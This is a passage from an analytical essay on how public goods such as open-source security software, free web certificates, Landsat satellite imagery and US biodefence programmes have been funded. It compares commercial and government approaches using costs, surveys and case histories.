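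A rough calculation suggests that OpenSSL's users had been spending too little on it. Six developers at $200,000 each would cost $1.2 million a year. If each of the half a million sites took a technician one hour to repair, at $50 an hour, the repairs alone cost $25 million, enough to pay the developers for about 20 years. The developers might not have caught this mistake, but they would also have been looking for others.

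Within weeks, a dozen large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund for neglected software, or $3.6 million in total. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. So businesses were willing to pay for shared security once they had seen how its absence could hurt them. Companies had also helped to find the flaw, which a Google engineer and the Finnish security company Codenomicon discovered independently.

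The new money went first to projects that people already knew were important. XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most Linux systems, depended largely on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022 he told users that health problems had limited his work and reminded them that the project was a hobby. Several accounts, probably fake, pressed him to accept more help. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had been sending useful improvements since 2021, and Collin gradually gave him control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let him take over many machines remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor a few weeks later because remote logins were taking half a second longer. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few computers in ordinary use.

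More money might have spared Collin the exhaustion that the attacker exploited. But the attacker also did more than two years of competent, unpaid work, which a well-funded project might have welcomed too. Someone has to review code even when it comes from a trusted colleague, and volunteers rarely choose to do this because it is tedious. AI-assisted repair of open-source software may reduce the effort involved.

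### Let's Encrypt

Encryption is also the best evidence that a commercial internet can pay for shared protection. A browser trusts an encrypted website only if a recognised authority has issued it a certificate, which confirms that the site's encryption key belongs to its web address. For years most authorities charged an annual fee, and website owners had to install and renew certificates by hand, so many small sites went without encryption.

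Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing free certificates in 2015. A website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the address by placing a file at a location Let's Encrypt specifies, and receives the certificate within seconds. By early 2020 the service had 13 full-time staff and a budget of about $3.35 million, and it covered 192 million websites, so each site cost less than two cents a year. Corporate sponsors, which have included Mozilla, Cisco and Google, provide most of the money, and grants and individual donors provide smaller sums. A company that makes a browser or rents out servers gains enough from a safer web to help fund the service, even though its rivals benefit too.

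According to Let's Encrypt, the share of page loads that were encrypted rose from 58% in mid-2017 to 81% in early 2020. Other companies contributed to this rise. Google's Chrome browser, for example, began marking every unencrypted page as "not secure" in 2018. Encryption stops eavesdroppers, but an encrypted website can still be fraudulent, because fraudsters can get free certificates too. Browsers could encrypt traffic by 1995, but small websites had to wait another 20 years for a free and automatic way to use it.

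### Public-interest networks and advertising

Some people wanted part of the network to stay in public hands. The Cleveland Free-Net, which opened in 1986, gave local residents free email and community information over their telephone lines. In 1994 Senator Daniel Inouye proposed reserving up to a fifth of network capacity for non-commercial use. Kesan and Shah write that everybody attacked the idea, partly for technical reasons, and it was not adopted. The Free-Net closed in 1999, after cheap commercial access had removed much of the need for it.

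Cook worried that schools would lose access if commercial prices rose, but access grew. The share of American public schools with an internet connection rose from 35% in 1994 to 99% in 2001, and the share of classrooms rose from 3% to 87%. The market and the government both contributed to this growth. A 1996 law led to a charge on telephone companies that funded up to $2.25 billion a year in discounts for schools and libraries. Cook had suggested a similar levy on network companies' profits to pay for universal access.

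Cook counted 727,000 connected computers worldwide in January 1992, and by 2025 about 6 billion people were online. Cheaper computers and fibre would have brought many of them online whoever owned the networks, but companies had strong reasons to reach everyone who could pay even a little.

Companies also found a way to serve people who paid nothing. NSFNET did not allow advertising, but in October 1994, six months before the backbone closed, the online magazine *HotWired* began running banner advertisements. By 2024 internet advertising in the United States was worth about $259 billion a year. Charging users for a public good is difficult, but companies can charge advertisers instead, so people with no money to spare can use search engines, maps and email.

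The drawback is that a service funded by advertising has to please advertisers. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then graduate students, warned in 1998 that search engines funded this way would be biased towards advertisers, and argued for a transparent search engine in the academic world. They founded Google the same year, and it began selling advertisements in 2000. Advertisers also pay to know who is looking, which gives companies a reason to collect personal data. As advertising moved online, American newspapers' revenue from it fell from about $49 billion in 2005 to about $10 billion in 2022. That money had paid for much of the country's local reporting, a civic use that advertisers supported only incidentally.

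Wikipedia shows that a large civic service can do without advertising. It started in 2001 with support from a for-profit company, Bomis. In 2002 many of its Spanish-language volunteers left to start their own encyclopedia, partly because they feared that Bomis would add advertisements. Wikipedia has never carried any. Volunteers write the articles, and a non-profit foundation has run the site since 2003. In the year to June 2023 the foundation raised about $180 million, mostly from small donations, and spent only about $3 million on internet hosting.

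Wikipedia probably needed the commercial internet. In 1992 it would have had few possible readers and fewer editors, and hosting would have cost far more. But it is the only non-profit among the world's most visited websites. Its model seems to succeed where millions of people enjoy doing small pieces of the work, which is less true of checking encryption software or attending council meetings.

### How far the case supports the claim

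The share of network activity for defensive and civic uses almost certainly fell, since NSFNET's rules had reserved the whole backbone for research and education. Nobody has measured that share consistently, but it matters little when total activity has grown so much. Defensive and civic uses still grew in absolute terms, with more people now working on internet security and far more public information free to read than when the government owned the backbone.

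There is good evidence of a shortfall in shared security software. OpenSSL was cheap to maintain and protected a huge number of people, but its users left the work to a handful of developers. The evidence is weaker for civic information, because the loss of local reporting has to be weighed against the gains from Wikipedia and free search, and there is no common measure for comparing them. The evidence for delay is the strongest. Companies funded OpenSSL properly only after Heartbleed, and free certificates took 20 years to arrive. In both cases the solution cost a few million dollars and used methods engineers already understood, so earlier funding could plausibly have brought it sooner.

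Keeping the internet non-commercial was not realistic. By 1991 private networks could bypass NSFNET through their own exchange, so a stricter policy would probably have left a small academic network beside a large commercial one. Even Cook, who wanted the network either publicly provided or regulated, thought commercialisation was inevitable. France built a state-run system, Minitel, and gave away millions of terminals. Minitel reached ordinary homes a decade before the internet did, but private companies sold services on it from early on, and it closed in 2012 after the internet overtook it.

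The realistic alternative was the same handover with conditions. The NSF could have required fair connection between networks, as regulators already did for telephones, and set minimum standards for the exchange points. It could also have permanently funded shared security software. NSFNET had cost the agency more than $200 million, so $1.2 million a year for this software would have been a modest addition.

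It is less certain that the government would have spent the money well. Until 2000 it restricted exports of strong encryption, largely because its intelligence agencies wanted to read foreign messages. One possible redesign that Kesan and Shah mention would have let a few designated organisations monitor traffic. If the government had taken charge of the network's security in 1995, it might have made the network harder to attack but easier to spy on.

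## What does satellite imaging show about charging for a public good?

Landsat, a series of American government satellites, has photographed the Earth's land since 1972. Its pictures were at first fairly cheap, then expensive, then free, and few other goods have gone through all three stages. This makes Landsat a cleaner test than the internet, where so much changed when it became commercial that it is hard to tell which changes commerce caused. Landsat was still not a true experiment, because computers and the internet improved over the same years.

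Each Landsat image, or scene, covers a square about 115 miles across. A pixel from the current satellites is 30 metres wide, which is small enough to show a field or a burnt forest but not a car.

### From public to private and back

A digital scene from the Landsat satellites cost $200 in 1979, according to the US Geological Survey, which keeps the archive. In 1984 Congress passed the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act, which required the government to hand the Landsat programme to a private operator. Supporters hoped that sales would grow enough to pay for new satellites. EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes Aircraft and RCA, took over in 1985. It charged up to $4,400 a scene and barred customers from sharing the images. John Schott, a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, recalled that for years his graduate students built their research around one image because they could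 not afford more.

The business never came close to supporting itself. In 1989 the government ran short of money to operate the two working satellites and told EOSAT to switch them off, though emergency funding arrived in time. EOSAT skipped many pictures that had no obvious buyer, which left gaps in the record of how land has changed that later price cuts could not fill.

Congress abandoned the plan in 1992, but accounts differ on when the commercial period ended. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, date the end to 1995, when the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could legally share images. USGS says EOSAT ran the programme until 2001. Both dates make sense, because EOSAT and its successor kept operating the older satellites after the terms for scientists had eased.

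The government launched Landsat 7 in 1999 and sold its scenes for about $600 each. In fiscal 2001, the best year before the images became free, USGS delivered 25,000 scenes, which would have brought in about $15 million at that price. Landsat 8, which NASA launched in 2013, cost about $850 million.

Much of the sales revenue was public money. Barbara Ryan, then a senior USGS official, found that the buyers were largely other federal agencies, universities with government grants, and defence contractors. Each agency also had to pay staff to handle the sales. Ryan and her counterpart at NASA signed a new policy in January 2008, and free downloads began that October.

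### What happened to demand

| Period | Scenes distributed |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2001, the best year with a charge | 25,000 |
| Fiscal 2009, the first year without one | More than 1 million |
| 2011 | 2.9 million |
| 2017 | 22 million |

USGS has also published daily figures of 53 scenes before the change and 5,775 after it. The first works out to about 19,000 a year, which is presumably typical of an ordinary year, while the 25,000 figure is for the best year. The second works out to about 2.1 million a year, which fits the early years of free access. By 2017 the rate was about 60,000 a day.

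Besides the price change, the internet and faster computers contributed to the growth. Ryan's argument for free images relied on the internet, which had cut the cost of delivering another copy to almost nothing, and scientists needed faster computers to handle thousands of scenes at once. But many scientists already had good internet connections in 2007, and distribution rose at least fortyfold from its previous peak within a year of the price change. The growth after 2011 probably owes more to computing.

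Downloads are also a poor measure of benefit, since a program can fetch thousands of scenes that nobody looks at. The best evidence that the extra downloads mattered is work that nobody could have paid for at the old prices. In 2013 Matthew Hansen and colleagues at the University of Maryland and elsewhere published a map of global forest loss since 2000, made from about 654,000 Landsat images. At $600 each, the images alone would have cost about $390 million. Before 2008, according to Wulder, a researcher was lucky to get one clear image of a forest per growing season.

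### How much are the images worth?

USGS has estimated Landsat's annual benefit to users three times, at $2.19 billion for 2011, $3.45 billion for 2017 and $25.6 billion for 2023. Landsat's usefulness probably did not grow sevenfold in six years, so the last jump is a reason to be wary of all three estimates.

Straub, Koontz and Loomis (2019) explain in *Economic Valuation of Landsat Imagery* how they produced the 2017 figure. They emailed about 28,000 registered users, and about one in six replied. Respondents had to imagine that Landsat was no longer available and say whether they would pay a certain price, out of their existing budget, for one equivalent scene. The price was chosen at random from 13 amounts between $55 and $4,400. Respondents then saw a higher price if they had said yes and a lower one if they had said no. The economists used the answers to draw a curve showing the share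 of users who would pay at each price.

For American users, the curve crosses 50% at $56, which is the median value of a scene. The mean was $183, because a small group said they would pay far more than everyone else. Straub and colleagues multiplied mean values by the number of scenes people had downloaded to get the total.

This method makes the total depend heavily on a few people. In the earlier survey, 5.5% of users said they would pay $5,000 or more for a scene, according to NASA. Their answers helped raise the mean for established American users to $912, while the median was $182.

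Stated willingness to pay is weak evidence because respondents don't have to pay. Users can name a high price to show support for Landsat or a low one to discourage a fee. Nextgov's *The U.S. Government Wants to Start Charging* (2018) reported that the Interior Department had asked its advisers about charging again, so users had reason to fear a fee that year. Straub and colleagues tried to reduce such protest answers by telling some respondents that the fee would pay for the next satellite. The median barely moved, from $56 to $53. That is mildly reassuring, though both groups may have given low answers for the same reason.

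Two other errors make the estimate too low. By 2018 Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites were also giving away images, so many respondents were saying how much more they would pay for Landsat than for a free substitute. About a fifth would pay nothing extra, or a dollar. The estimate also leaves out everyone who uses Landsat through another product, such as Google Earth.

People who download many scenes value each one less. Long-standing users who took few scenes valued each at $332 on average, while newer users who took many valued each at $89. Heavy users account for a large share of downloads, so applying the average user's $183 to every scene probably overstates the total benefit. If every American download were worth $89 instead, the 2017 benefit within the United States would fall from $2.06 billion to about $1 billion. That single year's benefit would still exceed what Landsat 8 cost to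 build and launch.

### What a fee would destroy

The survey is more useful for showing how demand falls as the price rises. At $56 a scene, about half of American users would still buy, and at $183 about 17% would. These estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 25% to 70% at $56 and 6.5% to 38% at $183.

Suppose 100 users each want one scene, and making another copy costs nothing. Half of them drop out at a price of $56. They value a scene at between $0 and $56, so we can use the midpoint, $28, as an estimate. Another 33 drop out at $183, and the midpoint for them is about $120.

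| Price | Users who buy | Revenue | Value lost by those who go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 | $0 | $0 |
| $56 | 50 | $2,800 | About $1,400 |
| $183 | 17 | $3,111 | About $5,300 |

The revenue is a transfer from users to the agency, not a gain to society. The last column is a pure loss, because the extra copies would have cost nothing. Raising the price from $56 to $183 brings in about $300 more and destroys another $3,900 of value. Using midpoints probably overstates the losses a little, since more people are near the bottom of each range than the top, but the higher fee would still destroy more value than it raised in revenue.

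Paying for the satellites through taxes also does damage, though. US government guidance long assumed that each dollar raised in tax costs the economy about an extra 25 cents. By the figures above, the $56 fee costs 50 cents for each dollar it raises and the $183 fee costs about $1.70. A very low fee might therefore do no more harm than a tax. But the agency would have to bill people, and even a small fee per scene would stop projects that need hundreds of thousands of scenes. Straub and colleagues expected the remaining customers to be mostly long-standing users who download little.

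### Who gained from cheaper data

Nagaraj and colleagues used about 24,000 scientific publications to study what happened when Landsat images became cheaper and easier to share in 1995. Easier access should help research most in places with more good images. They therefore compared places that Landsat had photographed well by 1985 with places where it had fewer good images, often because of cloud, to separate the effect of better access from that of a growing interest in the environment.

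They estimated that the change roughly tripled the number of articles about the well-photographed places, relative to the others. Highly cited articles increased sixfold, but they were so rare that this meant few additional articles. Researchers in developing countries and at lower-ranked universities gained disproportionately, and those who started using Landsat after the change tended to study neglected places near their homes. A scene still cost $2,500, so permission to share may have mattered as much as the discount. Covering three areas on two dates would take at least six scenes, which cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it.

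Businesses also gained from public images. Gold prospectors can use them to find faults and unusual rock. Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, measured the images' effect using differences in cloud cover and in when Landsat first captured each region. The rate of significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after Landsat covered a region, and the share belonging to newer, smaller companies rose from about 10% to 25%, presumably because large companies could afford their own surveys. This weakens the case for keeping the data free for scientists but charging businesses, because the fee would be hardest on the newcomers who benefited most.

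### A second attempt at commercial Landsat

NASA had planned to follow Landsat 9 with a three-satellite mission called Landsat Next. In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed restructuring the mission while NASA looked for cheaper options, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request would cut NASA's spending on Earth science by more than half, to $1.02 billion, and fund one last government Landsat while preparing a commercial replacement, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President’s Budget Request* (2026).

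The House Appropriations Committee resisted cuts to NASA, recommending $1.325 billion for Earth science, including $110 million for Landsat Next, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. It also opposed proposed cuts to USGS, Villafranca (2026) reported in June in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*. USGS's *Landsat 10* describes a single new satellite, due in 2031, whose data will remain free.

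A commercial replacement for Landsat could avoid the problems of the EOSAT years if the government paid a company to take the pictures and then made them free to everyone. Those problems came mainly from charging for copies, not from private ownership of the satellites. The contract would have to cover places that no customer wants pictures of and require measurements consistent with the older ones, because scientists use Landsat to compare the same ground decades apart.

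### Who pays for private satellites?

Private companies now sell much sharper images than Landsat's, and some of their best-known products began with military or intelligence money. Keyhole made software that let people fly over a digital globe made from aerial and satellite photographs. In 2003 In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA had set up, invested in Keyhole, working with the Pentagon's mapping agency. Google bought Keyhole in 2004 and released the software free the next year as Google Earth, which also draws on Landsat. Intelligence agencies helped pay for a tool that became useful to schools, conservation groups and reporters, but Google's advertising income made it free.

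Planet, another Californian company, operates a large fleet of small satellites that photograph most of the Earth's land every day. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That purpose concerns environmental and social change, but armed forces and governments are driving the company's growth. Its quarterly revenue rose 58% to $116.1 million on demand for defence services and for satellites that governments control themselves, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Planet Labs posts its first adjusted quarterly profit on 58% revenue surge* (2026). Recent business included an $8 million award from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a satellite for the Swedish armed forces.

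Other companies depend on similar customers. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, agreed to buy up to $3.24 billion of images from Maxar over ten years. Hedge funds that buy images to count cars are a small market by comparison. The industry's incentive is therefore mainly to serve the military, at least with sharp images. Economically, this differs little from an incentive to serve commercial buyers, because an intelligence agency is also a paying customer.

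Military demand has helped civic users too, because a satellite that an army pays for can also photograph a forest or a mass grave. In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger lists investigations that relied on such images, including investigations of mass graves in Ukraine, internment camps in China and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The investigators could not have paid for a satellite themselves.

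The drawback is that the largest customer can also ask companies to withhold images. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to one company's pictures of the war zone in Afghanistan, for about $1.9 million in the first month. In 2026 the American government relied more on requests. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring access to its Middle East images. But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reported that in November the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones. Ballinger says companies comply because the American government is their biggest customer.

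One argument for the limits is defensive. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported in December that officials and members of Congress fear Iran uses the pictures to aim at American bases. An image that helps an investigator count destroyed houses may also help a missile crew check its aim. A short delay in releasing images would solve part of the problem, because troops and launchers move, and investigators could still count the ruins later. It would help less with fixed targets such as runways, and relief workers sometimes need pictures within hours.

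Publicly owned satellites face this pressure too. Europe's Copernicus programme, which includes the Sentinel satellites, gives its images away much as Landsat does. In July 2026 the European Union agreed to delay the programme's images of the Gulf by 24 hours after an American request, according to Voice of Vienna's *EU* (2026).

Civic users have more say when somebody buys images on their behalf. In 2020 Norway agreed to pay about $44 million for sharp pictures of the world's tropical forests, mostly from Planet, and let anyone use them for non-commercial work such as spotting illegal clearing. Rufin, Meyfroidt and Akinyemi (2025) call for wider access to commercial archives. Morrison points out in *Open All of the Satellite Imagery Archives* that the archives are among imaging companies' most valuable assets, yet most potential users will not pay to see them. Companies may still refuse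 to give old images away because a few customers pay for them. But they would probably lose little in sales on most old images, so a government or donor might be able to buy public access for much less than it would cost to take the pictures again.

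## Why does biotechnology leave biodefence to governments?

A smallpox drug may never have a patient, unlike cancer and diabetes drugs, which gain new customers every year. Biodefence, meaning protection against natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, therefore depends mostly on public money. The United States has tried several ways of spending that money since 2001, with mixed results.

### Why private demand is missing

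Suppose a disease has a 2% chance of breaking out in any year. A drug against it would cost $500 million to develop and would prevent $20 billion of harm in an outbreak. Over ten years of patent protection, the chance of an outbreak is about 18%, so the expected benefit is about $3.7 billion, more than seven times the cost. But the drug's developer would sell nothing in years without an outbreak. To break even on average, it would have to collect about $2.7 billion during the outbreak, from frightened people or from a government under pressure to protect them.

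Governments are unlikely to let a company charge high prices for a biodefence drug during an attack. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans and made 17 others ill. Demand jumped for Cipro, an antibiotic that Bayer sold. The US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent, and Bayer agreed to sell the government 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.77, which saved the government $82 million. Bayer could afford the discount because Cipro already earned it more than $1 billion a year from ordinary infections. A company whose only product treated anthrax would have had no other sales to make up for the lost revenue.

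Households could buy protection in advance, as they buy smoke alarms, but few do, partly because they expect the government to hand it out in an emergency. The risk of lawsuits also deters manufacturers. When the United States planned to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu in 1976, insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers until Congress took on the liability.

Companies therefore saw little reason to invest the hundreds of millions of dollars that a treatment for a rare threat would need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

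### Project BioShield and VaxGen

In 2004 Congress tried to make the government the customer that biodefence companies lacked. The Project BioShield Act came with $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. The government would promise to buy a product that did not exist yet, the company developing it would use the promise to raise money from investors, and the government would pay mainly on delivery. Economists call this pull funding. It protects taxpayers, because a company that fails to deliver bears most of the loss.

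The first contract went to VaxGen, a small Californian company whose HIV vaccine had failed in trials the year before. BioWorld reported that the government agreed to pay $877.5 million for enough of a new anthrax vaccine to give 25 million Americans three doses each, which works out to under $12 a dose.

The vaccine proved unstable. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would not let VaxGen start a trial that the contract required, and in December 2006 the government cancelled the deal, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006). *Project Bioshield* (2007), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, divided the blame. Officials had signed the contract when the vaccine was at a very early stage, VaxGen had accepted unrealistic terms, and neither side knew at the start what evidence the FDA would want before allowing emergency use.

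VaxGen had won government development contracts for the vaccine in 2002 and 2003, together worth roughly $100 million. But the BioShield contract paid mainly on delivery, and a small company still needed money for the remaining years of testing and factory-building. A large drug company could have paid for that work itself, but it had more profitable projects. The Associated Press reported that by 2006 BioShield had discouraged many potential contractors.

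On the day the government cancelled the contract, President Bush signed a law creating the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA pays companies while they are still developing a product, an approach economists call push funding. The law also let BioShield pay companies for reaching milestones, money they could keep even if the product later failed. Taxpayers took on more of the risk, which meant more companies could afford to take part.

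This worked better. By 2009 the government had stockpiled 17 products against six threats, according to BARDA's *CBRN Medical Countermeasures Stockpile Building Programs*. By 2020 the FDA had approved more than 50 products that BARDA had supported. But a count of products does not measure how much protection they give. Most have never been used in the emergency they were designed for, though that alone doesn't make them a waste.

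Government biodefence budgets are small by the standards of the drug industry. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave BARDA about $1 billion for research and development, and BioShield $825 million for purchases. The drug company Merck alone spent about $18 billion on research in 2024. That averages $1.5 billion a month, which is more than BARDA's research budget for the whole year.

When the government is the only buyer, the market can also end up with a single supplier. After VaxGen failed, the only licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States was an older one made by what is now Emergent BioSolutions. For most of the 2010s, that vaccine took up nearly half of the national stockpile's budget of roughly $500 million a year. Officials meanwhile put off replacing the masks they had handed out in the 2009 flu pandemic, and hospitals ran short of masks in 2020. Some of the vaccine spending was avoidable.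 GAO had warned that expired doses could cost more than $100 million a year unless the stockpile shared its supply with the armed forces, which vaccinate troops continually.

### Antibiotics that doctors keep in reserve

Antibiotics have more potential buyers than anthrax vaccines because bacterial infections are common, but new antibiotics can still sell poorly. Each use of an antibiotic gives bacteria a chance to become resistant to it, so doctors often hold a new one back until the older ones fail, as CIDRAP's *Antibiotic developer Melinta files for bankruptcy* (2019) explains. A patient who does get the new drug usually takes it for only a week or two, whereas a diabetic may take insulin for life.

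Much of a reserve antibiotic's value is insurance. Someone having a hip replaced is safer if the hospital has a drug that works when others fail, even if she never needs it. But the hospital pays only for the doses it uses, so the manufacturer earns nothing for protecting patients who never take the drug.

The market for a new antibiotic can be small, as a group of bacteria called CRE shows. CRE resist carbapenems, which doctors use when most other antibiotics have failed, and they infected about 13,100 hospital patients in the United States in 2017. If each patient had received a new drug at $10,000 a course, sales would have been $131 million, shared among the companies with a suitable drug.

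Achaogen was one of those companies. The FDA approved its antibiotic plazomicin, sold as Zemdri, in June 2018. Sales that year were $783,000, while the company's operating losses were more than $189 million, according to One Health Trust's *New antibiotics are urgently needed but economics stand in the way* (2022). Achaogen filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that investors had valued the company at more than $1 billion in July 2017, and that buyers paid $16 million for nearly all its assets.

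The drug had weaknesses of its own. The FDA approved it for complicated urinary infections but not for bloodstream infections, where the main trial in resistant cases had enrolled only 39 patients. Hospitals were also mostly buying rival new antibiotics. In the year to January 2019, two rival drugs for CRE had estimated sales of $92.7 million and $7.9 million, according to CIDRAP's *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics*.

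Still, sales of plazomicin and its two rivals totaled only about $101 million, less than Achaogen's losses for the year. Other companies with approved antibiotics failed too. Melinta went bankrupt in December 2019. Tetraphase, once worth $1.8 billion, sold itself in 2020 after heavy losses, according to *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria*.

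The Indian company Cipla bought the rights to plazomicin and kept selling it, so patients could still get the drug. The damage is mostly to future drugs, because investors have seen several companies win approval and still lose nearly everything.

VaxGen and Achaogen both failed despite public money for development. VaxGen had a guaranteed customer but could not get its vaccine ready in time. Achaogen received more than $100 million from BARDA and won approval for its drug, but then found too few customers. Some health officials now want to pay for antibiotics by subscription, whether or not doctors use them.

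### Operation Warp Speed

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government paid for both development and purchases, on a huge scale. It launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 as a partnership between health agencies, including BARDA, and the Defense Department. The programme had committed about $18 billion by the end of the year. The main vaccine deals by August 2020 were:

| Developer | Initial commitment | Result in the United States |
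|---|---|---|
| Moderna | $2.5 billion | Authorised December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | $2.1 billion | Never authorised |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.95 billion, for doses only | Authorised December 2020 |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Authorised July 2022 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $1.5 billion | Authorised February 2021, later restricted |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | Never authorised |

A vaccine maker normally finishes its trials before it pays for large-scale production, since most candidates fail. Warp Speed paid for trials and mass production at the same time, accepting that some doses might be useless. It also backed six candidates. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the risk of ending up with no vaccine would be 70% with one candidate and about 12% with six. The real chances were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same viral protein, though they used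 three different technologies.

The two vaccines that arrived first used messenger RNA (mRNA), which gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus. Public and commercial money had both funded the research behind them. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania, funded partly by government grants, showed how to alter mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Government scientists and their academic partners later worked out how to hold a coronavirus protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies. Hussain Lalani and colleagues estimated in the *BMJ* in 2023 that the US government had invested at least $337 million in the relevant research before the pandemic.

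Private investors put in more money. Moderna had raised over $2 billion by 2020. Investors were hoping for profitable treatments, and BioNTech had worked mainly on cancer, so a defence against a new virus was partly a by-product. This supports the argument that commercial growth can make protection cheaper. But nobody had brought an mRNA vaccine to market before the government offered to buy hundreds of millions of doses.

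Estimates of the return are large but uncertain. Sumedha Gupta and colleagues compared how quickly American states vaccinated people with how many later died, and estimated that vaccination had prevented up to 140,000 deaths by early May 2021, a benefit worth between $625 billion and $1.4 trillion. Warp Speed was not responsible for all of that, since Pfizer paid for its own development and some vaccine would have arrived anyway. But if the programme was responsible for only a tenth of the lower figure, its benefit was still more than three times the $18 billion.

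Later estimates vary even more. Oliver Watson and colleagues calculated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths worldwide in their first year, based on reported deaths, or 19.8 million after allowing for unreported ones. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated about 2.5 million through 2024, because they assumed that the virus was less deadly and the vaccines less protective. Even preventing 2.5 million deaths is a large benefit for the money spent.

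### When the emergency ends

Funding for biodefence tends to fall once people stop being afraid. After the anthrax letters, Congress gave states and cities $940 million in 2002 through a programme to prepare for health emergencies. In 2020 the programme received $675 million, about half as much after adjusting for inflation.

Research also lacks funding. Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi, in Houston, had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials in 2016 but could not find anyone to fund the trials. No one had caught SARS since 2004, but the virus that causes it is closely related to the Covid-19 virus. A trial would have given researchers useful evidence about safety and dosing before they needed it, though the vaccine might not have worked against Covid-19.

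The pattern continued after Covid-19. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for about $82 billion over five years to prepare for future pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. That spring mpox, a relative of smallpox, began spreading in rich countries. BioShield had paid for a smallpox vaccine that also protects against mpox, but officials had let about 20 million doses expire without fully replacing them. The stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses in the United States. Most of the rest of its supply was in Denmark, much of it not yet in vials.

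Voters may share the blame. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending with election results in American counties. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. They studied natural disasters such as storms and floods, but politicians probably face a similar incentive with epidemics.

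### The mRNA cancellations

A government can also change its mind about a technology. On 5 August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it was winding down BARDA's mRNA vaccine work, which affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS ended contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech and rejected proposals from companies including Pfizer and Sanofi. It said a few late-stage contracts could finish, but BARDA would start no new mRNA projects. In May HHS had already revoked Moderna's contract of nearly $600 million to develop a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*.

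Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He wanted to fund vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate, including whole-virus vaccines. Scientists told Science News that the official concerns about safety and efficacy were factually wrong. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) noted that the decision to end the contracts followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists.

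Kennedy had a point about infection, because protection against catching Covid-19 fades within months and new variants partly evade it. But protection against severe illness, the main reason for vaccinating, lasts longer. The claim about flu looks even weaker. In a trial Moderna reported in June 2025, people aged 50 and over who received its mRNA flu vaccine had 26.6% fewer cases of flu than those who received a standard vaccine.

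Speed, which matters most in a pandemic, also counted for little in the stated reasons. Moderna produced its first trial batch about six weeks after Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus. Manufacturers who grow flu viruses in eggs need about six months to deliver a vaccine against a new strain. In 2009 most of the American vaccine supply arrived after the autumn wave had peaked.

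The government continued to support some vaccine research. In May 2025 it had announced a $500 million programme for whole-virus vaccines, which it hoped would protect against many strains at once. That is reasonable to study, but Warp Speed funded three technologies because nobody could tell which would work, and dropping one makes the government more dependent on the others.

The consequences continued into 2026, when the FDA at first refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, then agreed to consider it. In June, FDA staff pointed to shortcomings in the data (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*), but the agency's outside advisers unanimously backed the vaccine. Moderna's chief executive had said in January that the company did not plan to start new late-stage vaccine trials, citing opposition from American officials. Development of the bird flu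 vaccine continued with help from CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, which offered up to $54 million for a late-stage trial, less than a tenth of the value of the contract that HHS had revoked.

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases funds much of the basic research. Officials have also ordered its staff to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*.

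Cancellations can make later contracts more expensive, even under a different government. A company that expects to lose a quarter of its contracts before it is paid will want a third more for each one. A drug company that loses one insurer as a customer can sell to others, but few countries buy anthrax or pandemic vaccines in bulk. Governments therefore get better value if companies trust them to keep their promises after the next election.

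### Who pays to screen synthetic DNA?

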